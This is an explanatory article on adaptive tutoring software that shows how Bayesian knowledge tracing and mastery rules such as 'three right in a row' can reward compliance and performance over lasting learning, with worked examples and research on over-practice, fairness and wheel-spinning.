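# Adaptive tutoring systems that optimize compliance rather than learning

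## What an adaptive tutor measures, decides and asks of a student

An adaptive tutoring system is a computer program that sets a student exercises, responds to the answers, and uses them to choose what the student does next. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, date the first classroom versions to the late 1960s. Those programs worked much like a textbook with questions in it. They gave the student a short passage, then a question, then immediate feedback on the answer. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers began building programs that follow a student through each step of a solution and offer hints along the way. The name "intelligent tutoring system" usually refers to these later programs. Mathematics and reading are common subjects, and some researchers count the language app Duolingo in the same family. The program is usually called a "tutor" for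 short, and a person who teaches one student is called a "human tutor".

An adaptive tutor gets all its information about a student through a keyboard or touchscreen. It can count correct answers, minutes, finished lessons and consecutive days of use, but it can only estimate whether the student will later be able to do the mathematics alone and on paper. A student can score well on all of these counts and still learn little, so a company that tunes its program to raise them may make students more compliant without teaching them better.

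### One exercise, start to finish

Kurt VanLehn, a researcher who builds tutoring systems, gave the standard description of their behavior in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006). He treats every tutor as a pair of nested loops. The outer loop runs once per problem and picks the next problem. The inner loop runs once per step inside a problem and gives feedback and hints.

Suppose Lena, a twelve-year-old, is learning to solve equations. The tutor shows her 3x + 5 = 20. She types 3x = 25, adding the 5 instead of subtracting it, and the line turns red. She asks for a hint, reads that she should undo the addition first, and types 3x = 15, which turns green. She then types x = 5, which also turns green. This step-by-step feedback and hinting is the inner loop, and tutors differ a good deal in how they run it. Andes, a physics tutor that VanLehn describes, gives a hint only when the student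 asks for one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, then the most widely used system of its kind, also gives a hint after two wrong steps in a row. A tutor for the database language SQL does not respond until the student submits the whole answer.

Meanwhile, the program has logged three steps, one error, one request for help and, say, 52 seconds. It uses this log to update its student model, which is whatever the tutor stores about a student from one problem to the next. In a simple tutor, the model may only record the student's place in a fixed list of problems. In a more elaborate one, it holds a separate estimate for each skill, or "knowledge component", which is a small unit of knowledge such as "undo an addition by subtracting". Lena's error might lower the estimated probability that she knows that skill from 0.55 to 0.45, while her clean last step raises the estimate for dividing both sides.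 Researchers call this process knowledge tracing and have several formulas for it.

The outer loop then chooses the next problem. VanLehn finds four common designs. In the first, the student picks from a menu. In the second, the tutor follows a fixed sequence. In the third, the tutor keeps assigning problems from one unit until the student has mastered it. In the fourth, the tutor matches problems to its estimates of the student's individual skills, for instance by choosing a problem that needs many skills she already has and two that she lacks. Under the fourth design, Lena would probably get something like 4x + 7 = 31 next, because it exercises the skill whose estimate just fell.

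Help within a problem and the choice of the next problem fail in different ways. A hint that gives away too much leaves Lena with a correct answer that she did not work out. A poor selection rule can keep her on one skill for a week, or push her past it on the first day. The failures also compound, because the tutor chooses the next problem using what it recorded during earlier ones. If it counts answers that came from hints as Lena's own, it will overestimate what she knows when it chooses her next problem.

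### Mastery learning and its appeal

Tutoring software that keeps a student in a unit until she has mastered it applies mastery learning, an older teaching idea that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom championed. In an ordinary class, everyone spends the same time on a topic, such as two weeks on fractions, and some students finish without understanding it. Mastery learning instead lets each student take as long as she needs to reach the same standard. This is attractive in a subject like mathematics, where a student who never understood negative numbers will keep meeting them in equations. The Queen Rania Foundation (QRF) in Jordan recommends the approach to schools for this reason, provided that pupils who fall behind get additional support. Without that support, the approach is unlikely to narrow the gap between them and the rest.

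Bloom also reported the field's most famous number in 1984, when he wrote that students with human tutors outscored conventionally taught students by two standard deviations. (The standard deviation, or SD, is the usual unit for such effects; a gain of one SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile.) Kulik and Fletcher reexamined the two studies behind this figure, both by Bloom's own graduate students, and found that the tutored students had also worked under a mastery system. Mastery learning without tutors accounted for 1.2 SD, and the tutors added 0.8. Other research on human tutoring points to smaller gains. Across five reviews, two of them older than Bloom's article, the median effect was 0.40 SD. Still, the two-sigma result gave software builders a target, and much of the gain came from mastery learning, the part that a computer can imitate most easily.

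An adaptive tutor can give each student in a class a different number of problems without adding to the teacher's work. But the program, rather than the teacher, then has to decide when a student has mastered a skill. It applies a rule to the student's logged answers, and the teacher's dashboard shows the result as "mastery."

### What reviews say about test scores

Good tutors have raised test scores. Kulik and Fletcher pooled 50 controlled evaluations and found a median gain of 0.66 SD over conventional teaching, enough to lift a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. But the gain depended heavily on the test, averaging 0.73 SD on tests written locally by evaluators or teachers and 0.13 SD on standardized ones. Kulik and Fletcher attribute the difference to alignment, because the local tests required the kind of problem solving that the tutors taught, while the standardized tests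 often required students to recognize an answer among several. Their explanation is reasonable, but the same difference would be expected if some students had learned the tutor's style of question and little else. Averages like these can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

Later reviews found smaller effects. Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, included only rigorous experiments in American schools and found 18 published between 2011 and 2021. The average effect was 0.27 SD, and 0.20 on standardized tests. It was 0.46 on tests students took right after using the tutor and 0.16 on tests at the end of the school year. Those last two averages come largely from different studies of different programs, and a single family of reading tutors supplied half of all the results, so the gap isn't good evidence that students forgot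 what they had learned. Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education*, also found mostly positive effects in 28 studies, with weaker ones where the comparison group used ordinary, non-intelligent software. Half of the trials lasted less than a week, short enough for novelty to explain part of a gain.

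Evidence on tutors built from large language models is newer. A running meta-analysis by Strohmaier and colleagues, which Stanford's SCALE Initiative listed in September 2026, puts the average effect of generative AI on mathematics learning at 0.57 SD. However, the SCALE Initiative's brief *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (August 2026) is more cautious about software that teaches students directly. It describes the software as promising for extra practice but finds no evidence yet to match that for intensive human tutoring. It also concludes that results depend as much on how teachers and parents use the software as on the software itself. An older case in Kulik and Fletcher's review supports this. One geometry tutor raised scores by 0.96 SD in the class of an experienced teacher, who walked around giving individual help while students worked. With two teachers new to the system, who graded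 papers while students worked, scores fell 0.23 SD below those of the comparison group.

### Learning, performance and compliance

Much of the disagreement over such numbers comes from a distinction that psychologists drew long before adaptive tutors existed. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that carries over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. In Lena's case, learning is what she can do later, without help, on somewhat different problems, and performance is how well she does today with the hint button available.

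Either learning or performance can improve without the other. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander a maze for ten days without food at the end. The rats seemed to have learned nothing, but when food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had been fed there all along. Krueger found something similar in people in 1929. One group kept studying word lists after they could recall every word, so their scores had no room to rise. Up to 28 days later, they remembered more than people who had stopped at the first perfect recall.

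Practising one thing repeatedly usually improves results within the session, while spacing the practice out or mixing it with other work usually improves what students retain afterwards. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the conditions that produce the most errors in practice often produce the most learning. A tutoring system that keeps the error rate low may therefore be choosing the worse schedule. Asking students will not show which schedule is better, because they tend to mistake their performance in practice for learning, and some come to prefer conditions in which they learn less.

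Compliance means doing what the system asks for and counts, such as logging minutes, finishing lessons and maintaining a streak, whether or not the student learns anything. Compliance is not bad in itself, since a student who never opens the program will learn nothing from it.

Suppose Lena practises on twenty equations of the form 3x + 5 = 20 and works out a shortcut: subtract the second number from the last, then divide by the first. Here it gives (20 − 5) ÷ 3 = 5, which is correct, and it works on every equation of this form. She finishes the set in her assigned half hour with 19 correct answers, so her compliance is complete and her performance is excellent. A month later, a paper test includes 5 + 3x = 20, the same equation with its terms swapped. She uses her shortcut, gets (20 − 3) ÷ 5 = 3.4, and writes that down instead of 5.

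In the early 1970s, some American schools taught mathematics with Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which students worked alone through cards or booklets and took a mastery test before moving on. A Penn State World Campus course page likens this arrangement to many self-guided computer programs now in use. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old in a sixth-grade class that Erlwanger visited to help struggling pupils. Benny was moving through the programme much faster than average, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils. But he had made up his own rules for fractions and decimals, which had got him through the tests with little understanding of either. The tests and records didn't reveal this, and his teacher, though attentive, hadn't noticed it. It emerged only when Erlwanger interviewed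 Benny and asked him to explain. This one case cannot show how common the problem is.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

VanLehn distinguishes learning events, which happen in the student's mind and can't be observed, from steps, which happen on the screen where the computer can observe them. Every tutor has to infer learning from steps, so it relies on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for one that is hard to measure. A proxy can be quite informative. In a 2026 study of a digital reading tutor, Nicholas Gage found that completing ten more objectives was associated with a gain of about three percentile points in a child's reading.

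Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Correct answers are a proxy for understanding, but they can also come from hints, lucky guesses, easy questions or shortcuts like Lena's. As long as nobody is trying to raise the number of correct answers, understanding may account for most of them. Once somebody does try, the number rises by whichever route is easiest, which is rarely understanding.

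Suppose the tutor can give Lena either another problem like 3x + 5 = 20, which she has a 95 percent chance of getting right, or 5 + 3x = 20, where her chance is 30 percent but she would discover that her shortcut fails. A program that picks problems to maximize correct answers will choose the familiar form every time. Her teacher will then see a higher success rate on the chart than if the tutor had given her the problem she could learn from.

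### Where the objective can slip

The aim can shift from learning to a proxy in four places. The first is the mastery rule, which determines from a run of answers whether Lena moves on. It can release her too early or hold her on equations she could already solve last week. The second is Lena's response to the rule. VanLehn notes that students may guess rapidly until the tutor accepts a step, and suspects that they can find a way to abuse any kind of help, however well designed. The third is incentives. If her teacher grades the minutes she spends, or the app awards badges for streaks, Lena has a reason to accumulate them whether or not she learns to solve equations. The fourth is the adjustment of the tutor itself, by people or by a training process. Product staff compare two versions and keep the one with the better numbers. A machine-learning system makes the same kind of selection automatically,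 changing its behaviour to increase a reward, which is the number its designers gave it to raise.

All of this can happen without bad intent. An engineer who tightens the mastery rule wants to be sure that nobody moves on unprepared. A teacher with 150 students needs some way to give credit for homework, and can count minutes the same way for everyone. The product team gets usage figures by Friday but state test results only in summer. Lena wants to finish before soccer practice at five. Students may also game human tutors. VanLehn, who tutored as a volunteer in college, sometimes suspected that his students were playing dumb to get the solution from him.

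## How the software decides that a skill is mastered

Under a mastery rule, the tutor computes a number from a student's answers and stops setting problems on a skill when that number reaches a cutoff. The best-known way to compute the number is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994 and many tutors still use. Simpler rules count right answers in a row or keep a running score.

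### Bayesian knowledge tracing

BKT treats each skill as a switch. Either Lena knows how to undo an addition or she doesn't, and the tutor can't see which. It stores a probability that she knows, and revises it after each answer using four fixed numbers, which Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, define for each skill:

- Prior knowledge is the chance that a student knows the skill before the first problem.
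- Learning is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up from one practice opportunity.
- Slip is the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrong anyway.
- Guess is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill answers right anyway.

Designers can fit these numbers to earlier students' answers or use defaults. The equation tutor in *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (Xia, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025) uses the same values for every skill: 0.25 for prior knowledge, 0.2 for learning, 0.1 for slip and 0.2 for guess.

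Each answer sets off two calculations. The first applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write p for the current estimate, S for slip, G for guess and T for learning. After a right answer, the revised estimate is

p′ = p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G]

The top line is the chance that Lena knows the skill and doesn't slip. The bottom line adds the chance that she doesn't know it and guesses right. After a wrong answer, the formula becomes

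p′ = pS / [pS + (1 − p)(1 − G)]

The second calculation allows for the possibility that she learned something from the problem:

new p = p′ + (1 − p′)T

In this example, the prior is 0.3, learning is 0.1, slip is 0.1, guess is 0.2, and Lena's first answer is right. Out of 100 students like her, 30 know the skill, and 27 of those answer correctly. The other 70 don't know it, and 14 of them guess correctly. So 27 of the 41 right answers come from students who know the skill, which makes p′ about 0.66, and the learning step raises the estimate to 0.69. A second right answer raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. The usual cutoff is 0.95, so the tutor passes her after three problems.

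If her third answer had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.63, and two more right answers would have raised it past the mastery threshold. Even a very long run of errors can't push the estimate below about 0.11, because the formula adds a chance of learning after every attempt, including the wrong ones. Three right answers in a row raise the estimate from that minimum to 0.951, so with these settings three in a row are always enough, whatever came before.

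The 0.95 cutoff is the minimum estimated probability that Lena has the skill, not the share of such equations she will get right. At an estimate of 0.98, her predicted chance of getting the next one right is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.89. Doroudi and Brunskill point out that choosing 95 percent means accepting that about 5 percent of students will move on without the skill. The accuracy of that 5 percent figure depends on the accuracy of the four parameters.

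### Passing a student who has not learned

Suppose the tutor offers Lena two possible answers to each problem, and she has no idea which is right. Her chance of guessing correctly is 0.5, but the model's guess parameter is still set to 0.2. She needs two tries on average to get one right answer. To extend a run by one, she must guess right again, and half the time she fails and starts over, so the average for each longer run is the previous average plus one, doubled. That gives 6 tries for two in a row and 14 for three. A student who has learned nothing passes after 14 tries on average, or somewhat sooner, because a single error doesn't always erase her progress under BKT. If her chance of guessing correctly were 0.2, a run of three would take 155 tries on average.

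The tutor's log of those 14 tries looks much like the log of a student who struggled for a while and then learned the skill. More practice doesn't correct the mistake, because anyone who keeps guessing will eventually produce the required run of correct answers. This happens even when students guess honestly, and it happens sooner when they guess on purpose to get through faster.

Lena's shortcut also inflates the estimate, even without lucky guesses, because BKT credits each right answer she gets this way to the skill of solving equations. If the tutor never sets 5 + 3x = 20, nothing in the formula will lower the estimate.

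BKT also doesn't account for forgetting. The classical model assumes that a student who has mastered a skill keeps it forever, as Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) explain in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*. If Lena's estimate is 0.98 in June and she solves no equations over the summer, it is still 0.98 in September. The formula also ignores the time between answers. Three right answers in two minutes raise the estimate exactly as much as three spread over three weeks, although students usually remember more after spaced practice. If Lena makes an error in September, the model can treat it only as a slip or as a sign that she never knew the skill, not as forgetting.

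ALEKS, a mathematics and chemistry program sold by McGraw Hill, sometimes gives students a randomly chosen question on a topic they have already mastered. Several weeks after mastery, students answered about 60 percent of these questions correctly, according to *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* by Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues (2025), who all work on ALEKS. The program decides mastery by a points rule rather than Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), and some of the errors were surely careless. Still, a teacher who sees a topic marked "mastered" would probably expect a higher success rate.

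### Right answers in a row, and scores that fall

Many programs skip the probabilities and pass a student after a fixed number of right answers in a row. ASSISTments, a free mathematics homework platform, has used three. The rule is easy to explain to a twelve-year-old, but it trades one kind of error for another, as a little arithmetic shows. These are the average numbers of questions a student needs before first completing a run, if her chance of a right answer stays the same throughout:

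| Chance of a right answer | 3 in a row | 5 in a row | 10 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing between two answers) | 14 | 62 | 2,046 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 | 42 |
| 90% | 4 | 7 | 19 |

Requiring ten right answers in a row makes it almost impossible to pass by guessing. But a student who knows the material and slips on one problem in ten will need nearly 20 questions on average to meet the requirement. In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about typing errors, any one of which can send a student back to more practice she doesn't need. Counting the share of right answers among the last few attempts avoids this problem but ignores their order. Three wrong answers followed by three right ones then score the same as alternating right and wrong answers, though the first pattern looks far more like learning.

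Even students who answer ten problems in a row correctly don't all know the skill equally well. Doroudi and Brunskill cite a 2011 analysis from Khan Academy, the online teaching site, in which students who had needed many problems to get ten in a row were more likely to miss the next question than students who had got their first ten right.

The rule also uses up class time. In a 2026 experiment in Hamilton County, Tennessee, some middle-school students had to get three answers right in a row before moving on, while others could skip ahead. The study plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), says the rule might deepen learning on the first exercise but leave fewer students time to reach the second before the 50-minute class ends. The researchers therefore planned to analyze the two exercises separately on a test a week later.

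ALEKS keeps a score instead. A right answer earns one point, or two if it directly follows another right answer. A wrong answer usually loses a point. Reading the worked explanation loses no points but cancels the bonus on the next answer. The program counts an unfamiliar topic as mastered at five points, which a student can reach with three right answers in a row. After five wrong answers in a row, it suggests trying another topic. Matayoshi and colleagues note that Doroudi proved in 2020 that this points rule is mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of BKT, so the similarity to the three in a row in Lena's example is not a coincidence.

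IXL, a practice site that many schools use, applies the same idea more harshly near the top of its SmartScore scale. The SmartScore runs from 0 to 100 for each skill and takes account of question difficulty, recent answers and consistency. Up to 70, right answers add a lot and wrong ones subtract little. IXL calls a student proficient at 80. At 90 she enters the "Challenge Zone", where the questions get harder, a right answer adds only 1 or 2 points, and a wrong one subtracts 3 to 8. According to IXL's guide for teachers and parents, reaching 100 takes at least 28 questions for most skills and may require up to 10 right answers in a row.

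A student who answers four in five of these hard questions correctly gains an average of one point per question under the mildest published values (plus 2 for a right answer, minus 3 for an error). Under the harshest (plus 1, minus 8), she loses an average of 0.8 points per question, so more practice at the same level of skill tends to move her away from 100.

IXL defends the falling score by arguing that a SmartScore can always recover, whereas a missed question permanently lowers an ordinary percentage grade, and that the larger drops give students more time on a topic. The company also says that 100 isn't the right goal for every skill or every student, and suggests stopping at 80 or 90. This leaves the teacher to choose the target, and 80 and 100 are very different demands, even though both look like "finish this skill" on a homework list.

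### The same cutoff under different models

Since the 1990s, researchers have built many alternatives to BKT. Deep knowledge tracing, for example, uses a neural network trained on students' past answers to predict whether the next one will be right. Such models usually predict better than BKT. But the probability that Lena will answer correctly differs from the probability that she knows the skill, so a company that switches from one to the other and keeps its old cutoff unintentionally changes its standard for mastery. With a slip rate of 0.1, Lena's predicted chance of a right answer can never rise above 0.9, so a cutoff of 0.95 would keep her practising forever.

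In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) ran six models on student records from four public datasets, covering American middle-school mathematics, Korean test preparation, an Australian university course on databases and Taiwanese school mathematics. For each model, they tried twelve mastery cutoffs between 0.50 and 0.99 and calculated how often students would have reached each one.

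On the American data, a cutoff of 0.80 passed 88.9 percent of student-skill records under BKT and 11.3 percent under deep knowledge tracing. BKT was stricter in the database course, where students got 72 percent of questions right. There, the same cutoff passed two-thirds of records under BKT and every record under the neural models. Raising the BKT cutoff from 0.50 to 0.80 barely changed how well students did on the five questions after passing. Under deep knowledge tracing on the American data, the same change raised their success rate by 13 percentage points, largely because fewer students passed.

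Part of the contrast may come from a weak BKT fit. Meng and colleagues report that their BKT models separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, and a model that can't separate students well will also respond little to a stricter cutoff. The records also came from students whose original software had decided what they practised, so the comparison can't show how a different cutoff would have affected their learning. It does show that a school can infer almost nothing about how demanding a product is from "0.80" alone.

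Two other 2025 studies are relevant to how high the cutoff should be. In one, Zhang and colleagues studied 543 students using Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor that operates in several African countries and gives ten questions per lesson. Students who finished a lesson with a BKT estimate of 0.98 or more got 83 percent right in the next lesson, compared with 69 percent for those between 0.95 and 0.98. Adjusting for differences between students and between problems reduced the gap to about 4 points. Because students weren't randomly assigned, even that remaining gap may not be an effect of the extra mastery.

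Between April 2023 and November 2024, ALEKS randomly assigned some topics a cutoff of three points and others a cutoff of five, whatever the student's starting level. Topics with the higher cutoff took an average of 6.6 minutes instead of 5.1, and students mastered slightly fewer of them. The higher cutoff improved later recall only slightly, mostly by less than 2 percentage points, and the gain shrank as the weeks passed. Students who had started a topic with a wrong answer gained more, a little over 4 percentage points at the peak. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the stricter rule also filters out some weaker students before the later question. The case for a higher cutoff looks weak for students who get their first question right.

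### Over-practice

Practice beyond mastery takes time that a student could spend on something she can't yet do. In 2007, Hao Cen, Kenneth Koedinger and Brian Junker tested whether a tutor could safely cut this extra practice. LearnLab's *Using learning curves to optimize problem assignment* describes the work, which began with old logs from a geometry tutor. Students' error rate on rectangle-area steps was about 12 percent on the first try and still 8 percent after 18 tries, so there was little left to learn from the repetition. Students got too little practice with trapezoids, where the error rate started at 76 percent and was still 40 percent by the sixth try, the most any student got.

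The researchers adjusted the tutor's settings and compared the new version with the old one in high-school classes. Students with the adjusted tutor finished in 12 percent less time, saving about 22 minutes, and their scores did not differ significantly on a test at the end or on another two weeks later. This doesn't quite prove that the extra practice was worthless. Matayoshi and colleagues point out that the faster group scored slightly lower on the delayed test, though the difference could easily be chance. Two weeks is also a short follow-up for school mathematics.

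*Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, a column published by the American Federation of Teachers, makes a reasonable case that knowledge lasts and skills become automatic only with sustained practice beyond mastery. Krueger's experiment with word lists seems to support this. But the timing of the practice matters. A 1992 review cited by Matayoshi and colleagues estimated that such gains last around 38 days for mental tasks, and LearnLab also accepts that lasting memory needs more practice, provided it is spread out. Doing eighteen rectangle problems in one week is a very different use of a student's time from doing them across a school year, and a rule that only determines when to stop doesn't determine how to space the practice.

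Over-practice persists partly because problems combine several skills. In the equation tutor that Xia and colleagues studied, 164 students in grades 6 to 8 took an average of 18.3 steps that required simplifying a division, 9.8 of them after mastering the skill. The same students averaged about one step on combining variable terms, and only 6.7 percent of them mastered it. Every equation ends with the same few easy steps, so a student who needs practice with the early steps has to complete the final ones as well.

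Their remedy is to end a problem early once every remaining step uses only mastered skills. If Lena has shown that she can divide both sides, the tutor would take over after she reaches 3x = 15 and move her to the next equation. It would not skip an easy step in the middle, because combining an easy step with a hard one can be difficult. In a simulation with 10,000 artificial students, this cut over-practice by up to 35.7 percent without leaving more skills under-practised. The reduction was largest when the tutor prioritized hard problems and close to zero when it prioritized easy ones.

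However, the simulated students never got discouraged, and Xia and colleagues warn that removing the easy steps makes practice harder and may drive real students away. Whether a step counts as over-practice also depends on the tutor's own estimate of mastery, so if that estimate is wrong, the tutor skips a step the student needed.

Students can also cause their own over-practice when the tutor lets them choose which skill to work on. Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, gave simulated students different habits of choosing and counted the unnecessary steps they took before mastering every skill. Most habits led to very few, about 1.7 on average in equation solving and 3.2 in reading graphs. But always choosing the skill whose mastery estimate would fall least after a wrong answer led to about 30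 in equations and 29 in graphs. A student who chooses this way keeps returning to skills she already does well, because a wrong answer lowers a high estimate only slightly.

The students were simulated, but the researchers note that earlier work had documented this kind of loss avoidance in real students, and it is a natural response to a progress bar that drops after an error. When the tutor limited the choice to the unmastered skills closest to the cutoff, the unnecessary steps fell to 1.8 and 3.2. This limit hardly affected students with other habits, so a tutor could preserve most of their freedom to choose.

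### Fast and slow learners

BKT normally uses one set of parameters for all students. As a result, in Corbett and Anderson's first study, students who made few errors got more remedial exercises than they needed, while students who made many errors got too few and did worse on the test than the model predicted.

Doroudi and Brunskill measured this with simulated students. Slow learners had a 5 percent chance of learning the skill on each problem and fast learners had a 30 percent chance, with slip and guess rates of 20 percent for both. A single BKT model fitted to a mixture of the two estimated the chance of learning at about 10 percent. That is twice the true value for slow learners, so the model overestimated how much they had learned after each lucky answer. With the cutoff at 0.95, the tutor passed 5.5 percent of slow learners who hadn't learned the skill, compared with 0.3 percent of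 fast ones. Requiring three correct answers in a row did worse, at 10.3 and 0.9 percent. But under BKT, fast learners did 269 percent more practice than they needed, compared with 89 percent for slow learners.

This is still much fairer than giving everyone the same worksheet. A teacher who assigned every student the same amount of practice would have to include about 46 unnecessary problems per student to make the gap between the groups as small as it was with BKT.

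Requiring five correct answers in a row from every student cut the share of slow learners who passed without the skill to 0.4 percent, but it roughly doubled unnecessary practice, to about ten problems per student in both groups. In the real records that Meng and colleagues analyzed, stricter cutoffs also kept weaker students from advancing at all. In the most unequal case, the quarter of students with the best earlier results reached the cutoff 3.26 times as often as the quarter with the worst. The gap in later performance sometimes appeared to close, but partly because so few weaker students remained in the comparison.

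The more promising fix is to have the model estimate each student's learning rate. Tschiatschek and colleagues built a version of BKT that starts with several possible rates and adjusts the weight on each as the student answers. They report that it teaches more effectively and more equitably than classical BKT. Doroudi and Brunskill judge fairness mainly by whether fast and slow learners end up knowing the same amount. Tschiatschek and colleagues also require a fair tutor to get each student to that point in the fewest possible exercises, so a tutor that bores fast learners with unnecessary practice fails their test too.

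Individual parameters don't help if students learn gradually rather than in a single switch. Doroudi and Brunskill ran a second simulation in which students improved a little with each problem, while the tutor still used BKT. When the tutor declared mastery, fast learners had a 60 percent chance of getting the next problem right and slow learners had a 49 percent chance. Fitting a separate BKT model to each group left the gap at 11 points and lowered the figures to 56 and 45 percent. Either way, the tutor would move slow learners on to the next unit when they were still more likely than not to get a problem from the last one wrong.

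## Practice that repeats without progress

A mastery rule can also fail in the opposite direction, by keeping a student on one skill long after the practice has stopped helping her. The rule assigns problems on a skill until the student masters it. This works if she learns a little from each problem, but if she learns nothing, the rule keeps assigning more.

Suppose Lena's class moves on to adding fractions, and she has never understood that 1/3 and 4/12 are the same number. The tutor gives her 1/3 + 1/4. She adds the tops and the bottoms and types 2/7, which the tutor marks wrong. She clicks through to the last hint, which gives the answer, 7/12, and copies it. The tutor lowers its estimate of her skill and gives her 2/5 + 1/3, and she types 3/8. Nothing in these problems explains equivalent fractions, so she will probably still be adding tops and bottoms and copying the answer on the twentieth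 problem.

BKT cannot represent this. If its learning parameter is 10 percent, it predicts that 65 percent of students who start without the skill will have it after ten problems, and 88 percent after twenty, so more practice always looks worthwhile. Lena's chance of learning from these problems is close to zero, but the model uses the same 10 percent for her as for everyone else.

### How often students get stuck

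In 2013, Beck and Gong named this problem "wheel-spinning", after a car whose wheels spin in snow or mud without moving it. They counted a student as wheel-spinning on a skill if she had ten opportunities to practise it without mastering it, with mastery defined as three right answers in a row. Each student-skill pair counted separately, so the same student could be wheel-spinning on adding fractions but not on solving equations. According to Wan and Beck, in *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning* (2015), the 2013 rates were about 31 percent of pairs in the Algebra Cognitive Tutor and 38 percent in ASSISTments.

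Such rates depend heavily on how researchers treat students who stop before their tenth problem. In ASSISTments records from the 2010–11 school year, the wheel-spinning rate was about 8 percent of student-skill pairs if every student who stopped early would have mastered the skill, and 45 percent if none would have. Wan and Beck found a rate of about 20 percent in records from the same year. *Decision Tree Modeling of Wheel-Spinning and Productive Persistence in Skill Builders* (Kai, Heffernan and colleagues, 2018) found that 12.3 percent of 287,093 pairs in the platform's 2014–15 records met the 2013 definition.

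*Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) applies a similar ten-attempt rule to practice sessions and finds no wheel-spinning in samples from two of its datasets. One of those datasets is from ASSISTments, which stops students after ten problems on a skill in one day. That limit may partly explain the result.

Changing the definition also changes which students count as stuck. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning*, compared two definitions on records from a geometry tutor and from two algebra sections of MATHia, Carnegie Learning's mathematics tutor. One counted students as stuck if they failed to get three in a row right within ten steps. The other counted them as stuck if BKT's predictions had levelled off below mastery. The last column below gives the number of pairs that both definitions labelled as wheel-spinning, as a share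 of those that either did.

| Records | No three in a row in ten steps | Predictions level off below mastery | Both definitions agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, first section | 6.6% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Algebra, second section | 0.56% | 2.17% | 14.1% |
| Geometry | 10.2% | 13.2% | 41.6% |

The definitions mostly matched for students who were clearly doing well or badly, but differed for those whose results went up and down. Chance also affects the three-in-a-row test. A student who guesses between two answers has a 51 percent chance of getting three right in a row within ten problems, so the test would miss about half of such students. A student who gets 70 percent of problems right has a 14 percent chance of failing it.

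There is no single rate of wheel-spinning, but even a low rate can take up a lot of time because stuck students do so many more problems. In Algebra Cognitive Tutor records from 2005–06, students did an average of 5 problems on the skills they mastered. On the skills they hadn't mastered after 15 problems, they did an average of 26 and got 8 right. Practice on these skills took up at least 351 of the 1,283 hours that students spent on skills they had not yet mastered.

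### What ten in a row costs

A strict rule can also hold students who aren't stuck. The last section's averages for right answers in a row come from a formula that works for any level of accuracy. If p is a student's chance of getting a problem right, and E(r) is the average number of problems she needs for r right answers in a row, then

E(r) = [E(r − 1) + 1] / p

Starting from E(0) = 0, the terms add up to 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^r, which simplifies to

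E(r) = (1 − p^r) / [(1 − p) p^r]

A student who must answer ten problems in a row correctly needs an average of about 19 problems at 90 percent accuracy and 115 at 70 percent. The less accurate student needs six times as much practice, although her error rate is only three times as high. At a minute per problem, she would spend almost two hours. These averages assume constant accuracy, so a student who improves along the way will finish sooner.

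A student who answers nine out of ten problems correctly may already know the skill, but if she must get ten in a row right to move on, how long she keeps practicing depends heavily on luck. In a class of 24 such students, about eight would finish in the first ten problems, while about three would still be working after thirty. Their teacher could easily conclude that those three were weaker.

Under this rule, every error also makes the assignment longer. *When the Finish Line Moves* (Lim, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder case in ASSISTments, where teachers can have the program add one similar problem after an error. It compared students who got the extra problem with students who made an error on the same problem sets but whose teachers hadn't turned the feature on. Those who got the extra problem scored about 4 points higher out of 100 on the next problem, but their odds of finishing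 the assignment were 18 percent lower. For a typical student, that means the chance of finishing fell from about 87 to 85 percent.

Weaker students gained more on the next problem but were more likely to quit. The longer assignment didn't fully explain the quitting, and Lim and colleagues suggest that students get discouraged when the goal moves. Teachers who turn the feature on may differ from those who don't, so this isn't proof. One extra problem is also a small change compared with losing a run of nine.

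### Persistence that works and persistence that doesn't

Some students who need more than ten problems do learn the skill. To find them, Kai and colleagues used an ASSISTments feature that asks students another question on a skill some time after they finish it. They called a student productively persistent if she answered three problems in a row correctly on or after the tenth problem and then got the later question right. If she never got three in a row, or got the later question wrong, they counted her as wheel-spinning.

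Of the 8,948 pairs that reached ten problems, 2,093 (23 percent) were productive and 6,855 (77 percent) were wheel-spinning. The real share of productive students was probably higher, because the count left out students who got three right in a row but never took the later question, while keeping all those who never got three in a row. A single question is also a noisy test, since a student can guess the answer or slip.

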